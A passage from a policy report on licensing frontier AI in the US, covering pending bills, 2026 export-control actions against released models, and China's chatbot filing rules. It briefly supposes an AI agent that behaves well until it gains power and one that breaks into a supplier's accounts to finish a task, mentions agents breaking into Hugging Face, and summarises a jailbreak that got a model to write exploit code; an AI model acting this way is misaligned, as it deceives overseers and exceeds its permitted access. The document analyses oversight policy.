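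Cotra thinks people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them. Companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that researchers can work out what good standards would look like. This is a strong argument against writing detailed tests into a statute now, but a weaker one against licensing itself, because an agency could refuse approval on the ground that the applicant has no good way to measure the risk either.

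### The decision and its conditions

METR concluded, roughly, that the risk was probably low but that Anthropic had not shown this. Given that conclusion, a licensing agency's decision would depend on the standard of proof.

Aguirre's top tier sets a fixed ceiling on risk, however useful the product is. Companies cannot negotiate the ceiling, and an agency can apply the same one to every applicant. But nobody can yet calculate the probability that a model has hidden aims, so the risk figure in an application may be little more than a guess. Based on METR's evidence, an agency that enforced a low ceiling would have had to refuse approval.

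A second standard requires the benefits to outweigh the risks. Marcus proposed it in 2023, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also use it. Suppose Porter would bring its users $2 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so Porter passes, though it would fail under a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. This standard allows valuable systems that a ceiling would block. But Larkfield and its customers get most of the benefits while strangers bear much of the risk, and an applicant could use optimistic sales forecasts to justify a great deal of danger. An agency that accepted METR's best guess would probably have approved Anthropic's models.

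Under the most lenient approach, an applicant would only have to prove that it followed good practice. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework came close to this with its four required programs. Inspectors can easily check compliance, and applicants know what they have to do. Anthropic might well have passed, since it published a long risk report and invited outside criticism. But good practice may not be enough when even the leading companies lack reliable methods.

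A sensible law could combine the three standards, requiring good practice from everyone, setting a ceiling for catastrophic harm and weighing costs against benefits for everything else. Opponents would reply that a ceiling nobody can prove they meet is a ban, and for some systems it would be. The disagreement is about who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a licensing law that puts the burden of proof on the applicant, the applicant loses.

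In Salvador's plan, if Porter falls short on one requirement, the review board can ask for more experiments instead of refusing a license. If the board decides that Porter cannot pass as it stands, Larkfield can retrain the model and repeat a large sample of the earlier tests, or ask for permission to use it for fewer tasks. For example, Larkfield might drop payments from its application and keep everything else. That is likely to be cheaper than retraining, and it would limit the permitted uses to those the evidence supports.

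The approval would specify where and how Larkfield may offer Porter, and could require emergency shutdown procedures, outside monitoring and continued security. The approval would not need regular renewal. Instead, Larkfield and the agency would keep testing Porter with the latest methods for bringing out its abilities, and Larkfield would report incidents and admit inspectors. Larkfield could retrain Porter to fix a newly discovered safety problem without taking it off the market if it told the agency, which might ask for some tests to be rerun.

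Larkfield could also start with a limited release, much as clinical trials expose a few patients to a drug before doctors may prescribe it widely. If 300 shops each gave Porter 100 jobs a day, Larkfield would have results from 30,000 real jobs after one day. These would be better evidence than laboratory trials, because Porter would be less likely to treat the jobs as tests. Failures would affect real shopkeepers, however, so the limits on payments and permissions would have to be tight. A system that behaved well until it had more power would pass this stage too.

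## Which agency would decide

Salvador would assign the decision on Porter to a new agency in the Department of Energy. Other drafters since 2023 have chosen an independent body, the Department of Commerce or licensed private firms. Two of the main bills give nobody an ordinary power to refuse approval.

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework proposed an independent oversight body but left the details to a later bill. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had wanted more specific criteria, wrote its own model law in 2024. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026.

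| Proposal | Agency | Coverage | Permission needed? | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Independent oversight body | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses | Apparently, though the main verb is "register" | The developer, subject to audits by the body | Not stated |
| Center for AI Policy model law, 2024 | New federal administration | "High-concern" systems | Yes, a permit | The applicant, which submits evidence | The administration |
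| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Department of Energy | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | No, but the developer must take part in testing | The department | Nobody, once the developer has taken part |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | New under secretary in the Department of Commerce | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for big spenders | No, but large developers must register | The developer, plus a licensed verifier at the largest companies | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |

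The Center for AI Policy's text comes closest to full licensing. It would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to sort systems into four levels of concern, and developers would need permits for high-concern ones. Companies with plainly harmless products, such as fraud detection software, could get an exemption by filling in a short form. Congress never took it up.

### Must a developer pass the tests?

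Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a covered system must take part in a federal evaluation program and hand over what the energy secretary asks for, which may include the code, training data and weights. Nobody may sell, release or open-source a covered system without doing both. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

Unlike a licensing scheme, the bill sets no standard that a system must pass before release. The department tests the system and gives the developer a formal report on the risks it found. If Porter were large enough for the bill to cover, and the report concluded that Porter could break into hospital networks, Larkfield could still lawfully release it the next day.

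The bill also leaves "participate" undefined and sets no time limit for testing. Larkfield might argue that it has participated once it hands over the weights, while the department might answer that participation lasts until the report is ready. Under the department's reading, officials could hold up a release by working slowly. A court would have to settle the question, and few companies would want to risk a penalty of $1 million a day to get a ruling.

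Hawley and Blumenthal intended the program to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing requirements. The secretary would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, and the bill mentions nationalization as one. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Anderljung and colleagues recommended the same order in 2023, building expertise first and adding strict powers later, but that order made more sense when dangerous systems seemed further away.

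### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The act's duties increase with the size of the company:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
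- A large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register.
- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor that the government licenses.

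The act would not cover Larkfield, because its model Porter took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train. Even if Porter had taken enough, Larkfield spends $400 million a year, or $1.2 billion over three years, so it could be a large frontier developer but not a very large one. In either case, no licensed verifier would have to examine Porter.

The government could do little about that. The FRONTIER Act lets a new under secretary of commerce for AI security raise the compute and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The compute threshold would need to fall over time, because training keeps getting more efficient. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary may propose a new definition of a covered system, but Congress must approve it by joint resolution. Neither official could order a review of Porter, even with evidence that it was dangerous.

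Under the registration duty, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This ban resembles licensing, but the statement covers only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the act gives no ground for rejecting a complete one. The penalty for violating the ban is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is roughly 1% of what even the smallest large developer spends on AI.

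The verifier has the much more demanding job of judging whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, for internal use as well as for release. It must report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier has seven more days to state whether that is enough.

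A model stays on sale even if the verifier's finding is unfavorable, though the under secretary is told and the public sees a redacted version of the report. The act fines companies that deny a verifier access or mislead the government, but it sets no fine for rejecting a correction. The under secretary's regulations must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, but the phrase appears among the rules for verifiers and may apply only to them. Stronger action is possible only when a catastrophic risk is present or impending. The verifier must then alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can issue an emergency order. A separate House bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

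Verifiers ask whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The act limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. A thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each would not count, even though their total exceeds $1 billion. The model must also have materially contributed to the incident by helping someone develop or release a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime, or by escaping control. The act doesn't tell verifiers how to value the benefits, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

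### Losing a verifier's license

To get a license, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods, staff and subcontractors. The under secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulations must require revocation on any of these findings:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
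- A change compromises its independence.
- Models it has verified fail the benefit-risk test.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It breaks its duties under the act.

When a model fails the benefit-risk test, the verifier keeps its license if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer is to blame for not carrying it out. A verifier has no such defense if its methods become obsolete. AISI found that reading models' written reasoning is quickly becoming less reliable as a method, so a verifier that relied on it could have been at risk of losing its license by the end of 2026, even if it had done careful work.

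Revocation matters more because victims would have almost no way to sue verifiers. The act makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes they fail to prevent. The only exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The practical argument for immunity is that no small firm of assessors could pay for a disaster and few insurers would cover one. But immunity also removes the financial incentive to take care that Shavell's model relies on.

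### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensed verifiers goes back to "regulatory markets", a 2019 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Clark worked on policy at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking AI systems, and the government would revoke the license of any that missed its targets.

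Hadfield and Clark thought governments lacked the staff and speed to write detailed rules for AI themselves. A private regulator can pay market salaries and change its tests in a week. Supervising five regulators is also easier for a government than supervising every model.

The objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and many securities with the highest rating turned out to be nearly worthless. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government must watch outcomes closely and be willing to revoke a regulator's license. That works well where failures are frequent enough to count. If a regulator of self-driving cars did its job poorly, accident figures would soon show it. But a regulator of frontier models might approve dangerous ones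 for years without a catastrophe, and the government could not distinguish it from a good regulator by outcomes alone.

A hypothetical example shows how weak the threat could be. Suppose a verifier has four clients, each worth $10 million a year in profit. A harsh report carries a 50% chance of losing the client, an expected loss of $5 million a year. If the verifier stays quiet instead, there is a 2% chance that the under secretary will find out and revoke its license, which would cost it all $40 million. The expected loss from leniency is $800,000 a year. Honesty would pay better only if the chance of discovery exceeded 12.5%.

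The FRONTIER Act could raise that chance by letting the under secretary order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, so another firm could recheck the work. Random checks would help more than checks after an incident. Officials might still hesitate to revoke a verifier's license if only two or three firms could do the job, since the largest developers would then have trouble finding an assessor. Apparently for this reason, the act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

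The act also departs from Hadfield and Clark's original idea, in which private regulators would set requirements that companies had to follow. The act's verifiers mostly advise, and the government has few ways to act on what they find.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

The main Senate effort of 2026 was a bill that Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the effort most likely to lead to action that year.

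US Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were meeting it, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) adds that the draft would involve the federal courts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft also included a power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

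A power to block a release is weaker than a power to license it, even if the same official holds both, because Larkfield can release Porter unless officials gather evidence and decide to block it in time. The duty of care would help them get the evidence, but only if they knew enough to ask for it.

John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, gave the talks some encouragement by saying that the threats were real and that President Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But by September 29 the Cruz-Klobuchar talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the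 November election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On October 7 Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, released a framework that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published nine days later, would let the government block a model only if a court agreed. It is also weaker than the FRONTIER Act on verification. The government could not remove a bad evaluator by revoking its license, because evaluators would not need one. The Next Web reported that safety advocates objected, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws, calling the passage "not precise enough".

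### Commerce, Energy or somewhere new

The 2026 House drafts all put the Department of Commerce in charge, but through different offices. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft that would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's existing AI testing center, a basis in law. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a center that would write voluntary guidelines under a director chosen by the commerce secretary. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A House Science Committee (2026) text from the same month would create a similarly named center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement laboratory. The FRONTIER Act,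 introduced a month later, would set binding rules and create a new under secretary.

Commerce already tests models and enforces export controls on chips. It also exists to promote American business, so officials who have to help companies sell abroad may be reluctant to tell them to stop. Energy runs the national laboratories, where scientists with security clearances work on nuclear weapons and supercomputers. The laboratories are suited to the classified tests in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, particularly for weapons risks. The department is less obviously suited to judging whether an agent that runs shops will respect its customers' spending limits.

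A new agency could have a single purpose, but it would start without staff and might receive an application from Larkfield before it had computers.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A department has one head, who answers to the president, while a commission has several members, usually from both parties, who decide by vote. Until 2026, Congress could also bar the president from dismissing commissioners without a cause such as neglect of duty. This arrangement would have given a company seeking a license some assurance that its politics would not matter, and its rivals some assurance that it would get no favors.

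The Supreme Court removed most of that protection on June 29, 2026. It ruled six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect them (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, so the officers who use it must answer to the president.

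The court ruled only on the Federal Trade Commission, but its reasoning applies much more broadly. The court treated writing binding regulations, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in federal court as executive powers, and a body that licensed AI systems would probably do all three. The majority also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Refusing Larkfield a license would fit that description. Congress could still create an AI commission, but it probably could not protect the commission's members from dismissal.

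The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court upheld job protection for the bank's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the decision narrow and stresses that the administration had not let the governor argue her case before firing her. On either reading, the decision offers little job protection to the leaders of an AI agency, which would have no such tradition.

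*Slaughter* also left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, from removal. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary might be one, because the commerce secretary would fill the post without a Senate vote. But earlier cases allowed such protection only for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority, and the under secretary would write the rules for the whole industry. The act does not protect the post anyway, so a president who disliked a verifier's findings could put pressure on the official who licenses that verifier.

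Congress can still limit the president's control by requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present for any decision, or more than a bare majority to approve one. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act.

Suppose an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to license a system. At least one member of the other party must then agree to each license. The president could fire both members from the other party, but the remaining three could not approve anything, and the companies waiting for licenses would complain. If revoking a license also took four votes, the same two dismissals would prevent the commission from revoking any, so a president could easily shield a favored company. Congress would do better to require four votes to grant a license and three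 to revoke one.

Defenders of presidential control argue that voters can punish a president, but not a commissioner, for a disastrous approval, and that a threat to national security may call for a decision within hours. These arguments are strongest for emergency orders. For routine decisions about which company may sell what, the danger of favoritism seems greater, and written reasons that a court can review would be a better safeguard than whatever independence agencies still have after *Slaughter*.

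### Staff, pay and deadlines

The most detailed plan for staffing is in an earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it in December 2024 with a bipartisan group of four colleagues. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review models before deployment, among other functions. The bill covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats but not loss of control, so its scope was narrower than that of the later bills.

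The office's head would have needed Senate confirmation and experience in national security. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal. The main federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year, far below what AI companies offer experienced researchers. The staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency, would each have lent at least one employee for a year or more.

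Fifty well-paid experts could examine a handful of models a year, which is another reason to keep the licensed class small.

The FRONTIER Act has nothing comparable. A critic points out in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* that the under secretary's post comes from a single line in the definitions. None of the nine sections that Rep. Trahan's office describes in its *Section-by-Section Summary* deals with staff or pay, and the registration fees would cover only the cost of registration. Yet within 180 days of the act's passage, the under secretary would have to write rules on safety frameworks, licensing verifiers and which modifications are substantial, and set up a system for reporting incidents.

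Verification would start even later. The largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to retain one. If the under secretary took the full 180 days to issue the rules and licensed a verifier immediately afterward, developers could wait until about 18 months after the act passed. If no firm qualified for a license, developers would never have to retain a verifier.

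Neither this act nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires a decision about a particular model, so neither sets a deadline for one. A true licensing law would need a deadline and a rule for what happens when the agency misses it. If the model is then approved automatically, Porter could go on sale without anyone having examined it, and Larkfield would have a reason to submit more documents than the staff could read in time. Automatic refusal would let an official who wants to hurt Larkfield block Porter by not reviewing the application.

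The Administrative Procedure Act already offers a middle course, because courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. A fixed deadline in the licensing law, perhaps 90 days for a new system and ten for a routine update, would give judges a clearer standard to enforce. The agency would still make the decision, and Larkfield would know when it could sue.

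## Release approval in practice: the United States in 2026 and China

In June 2026, before Congress had passed any of these bills, the US government forced two AI models off the market and persuaded another company to delay a general release. By then, China had required approval for public chatbots for almost three years. Neither country has the kind of license that the US bills describe, but officials in both have decided when general-purpose models may be released to the public.

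### Executive Order 14409

President Trump canceled a planned signing on May 21 because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, PBS reported. He signed an order on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Autonomy, generality and skill with biological weapons do not count toward that designation.

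The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether an upcoming model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and officials would then choose "trusted partners", such as power grid operators, to get the model early. The 30 days would end when those partners got the model, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

The order adds that nothing in that section of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section. The Commerce Department kept its existing powers over exports and used them ten days later.

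### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that sent most cybersecurity requests to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that defend computer networks.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government letter suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed when it sued for the government's records on AI. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

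The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that it most likely rested on a 2018 export law. Under that law, Commerce can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one this broad. Whether the law allows an order this broad is disputed.

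Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, but only verbally. It essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the report was poor evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on sale. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion,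 but the government has not published an analysis that contradicts it.

Officials may also have had other reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report that the administration had already asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says officials may have worried that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak to access Mythos, but only anonymous sources support this.

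### What changed before the models returned

In a letter on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". The letter did not mention Fable 5. Wingrove and Metz (2026) could not determine what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government (*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On June 30, Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

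During those 18 days Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

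By Anthropic's account, the filter blocked a technique that had revealed nothing special. The promises probably mattered at least as much, because they gave the government influence over models that did not yet exist. A licensing agency might impose similar conditions, but would normally do so before a product went on sale.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began discussing its next release with officials before the June 12 order. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

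*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI opened a preview of the three GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organizations on June 26. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names to the government and officials gave feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* found the criteria for choosing customers unclear.

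OpenAI's own tests had put the strongest model, Sol, below the company's highest cyber-risk threshold. Sol found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that government control of access should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the quickest route to a wide release.

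Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the models after technical tests and talks with executives. General release followed on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows what would have counted as failing, so the short delay could reflect an efficient review or an undemanding one.

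### The framework and the lawsuit over it

The administration completed its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline and reviewed the text with selected companies on August 4, but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

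People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open-weight models. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several offices would take part.

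The limit on employees goes further than most licensing bills because it restricts internal use. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, connects it to the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. However, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for launch, which employees might already have been using for months.

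Larkfield could not tell from these accounts whether the framework covers Porter. It could ask, but some developers were not invited to the briefing, and smaller ones worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval.

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participants. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1, and argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that each new model goes through the review before anyone can examine the rules. The first 132 pages of records arrived within two weeks, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

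The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records that it had found in response to a narrowed request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's list:

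- The framework itself is seven pages long and carries the date July 31.
- The only record on legal authority is a draft executive order from May 24.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails, tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release.

The emails run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were still clearing early customers two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. The government also withheld the framework under the exemption for national security secrets, although the White House had acknowledged that it was not classified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by November 6.

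### Was this licensing?

The events of 2026 supplied some parts of a license and left out others.

| Part of a license | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Framework since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None public | None public | A secret threshold and reportedly vague definitions |
| Application | None before release; talks with officials afterward | OpenAI showed officials the models and proposed customers | Developers may submit a model |
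| Reasons | No details in the first letter | General security concerns, mostly through anonymous sources | Not public |
| Deadline | None known | None known | Up to 30 days of government access |
| Appeal | None known | None known | None known |
| Conditions | Three promises, including cooperation on future models | A preview limited to approved customers | Secure storage, access logs and limits on employees |

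In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But the administration now sets standards for the most powerful models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public may have them. After June 12, every developer also knew what could happen to a company that refused a request. Sam Altman announced the limited preview of GPT-5.6 as "bad news", which suggests OpenAI would not have chosen it freely.

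Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who cowrote the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, also describes an "informal" licensing regime. He objects that it has no consistent rules and no firm limits on state power. Conner gives examples of how a president could abuse it, such as giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or approving the products of a company in which the president's family has invested. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a decision against the company was made for security reasons or as a reprisal.

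The administration responds that the framework is voluntary and that the executive order expressly disclaims licensing. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those of Mythos, not because they wanted heavier regulation in general. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

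The two companies were in different legal positions. For 18 days, Anthropic could not lawfully give a foreign national access to either model without a license. This requirement came after release and applied to two named products. OpenAI received a request, and no public document shows that ignoring it would have been illegal. But Anthropic had reportedly turned down a similar request, and an order followed within days. This doesn't prove that the refusal caused the order, because the Amazon report also reached the government, but a cautious company would probably avoid refusing. Conner's description therefore seems right in practice for developers of the strongest closed models. It fits open-weight developers poorly, since the framework reportedly leaves them out.

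Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework lets companies share models with foreign governments. If it does not, Britain's AISI could lose its early access to American models.

Critics of licensing can fairly cite 2026 as a warning about official discretion, but it is weaker evidence against a licensing statute, because most of what went wrong involved the lack of things a statute could provide. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Officials showed during the year that they can make a company switch off a hosted model within hours and can stage a launch through selected customers. It is unclear whether they can recognize a dangerous model, because they published neither their tests nor the results.

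### China's filing system

China has a standing procedure under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this requirement covers almost any general chatbot. It does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

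Officials review the application, and a covered service cannot lawfully open to the public until they accept it, so a "filing" is more than plain registration, despite its name. Under the broad definition in the US Administrative Procedure Act, it would count as a license.

The company tests its own service and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, with information about its training data, blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials check the application and may test the service themselves before sending the file to Beijing. A company whose app only connects to another company's approved model can use a simpler registration process.

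A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, describes the tests. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When the service is tested on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

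The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. The measures set no deadline for its decision, and lawyers who prepare applications commonly estimate that it takes three to six months. The regulator publishes the names of the services it accepts, but not its reasons for delaying others.

These tests mainly cover what a service says and do not single out autonomy. The 2024 document tells providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for AI that helps with malware or biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. Porter could refuse every forbidden political question, pass, and then break into a supplier's accounts to finish a job. A 90% pass mark would also be far too low for such behavior, because it would allow 100 failures in 1,000 trials.

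China's experience shows that a government can process hundreds of applications under written criteria. It also counts against the claim that any approval requirement must cripple an industry, since Nolan describes Chinese open-weight models as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. But nobody knows how much faster those developers would have moved without the requirement, and they can build and use a model internally before they file. A test for dangerous capabilities would be harder for an American agency to design than a test for forbidden content. The agency would also have to give reasons that could survive review by independent courts, which is much less of a concern for the Chinese regulator.

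## Suspending a license and withdrawing a released model

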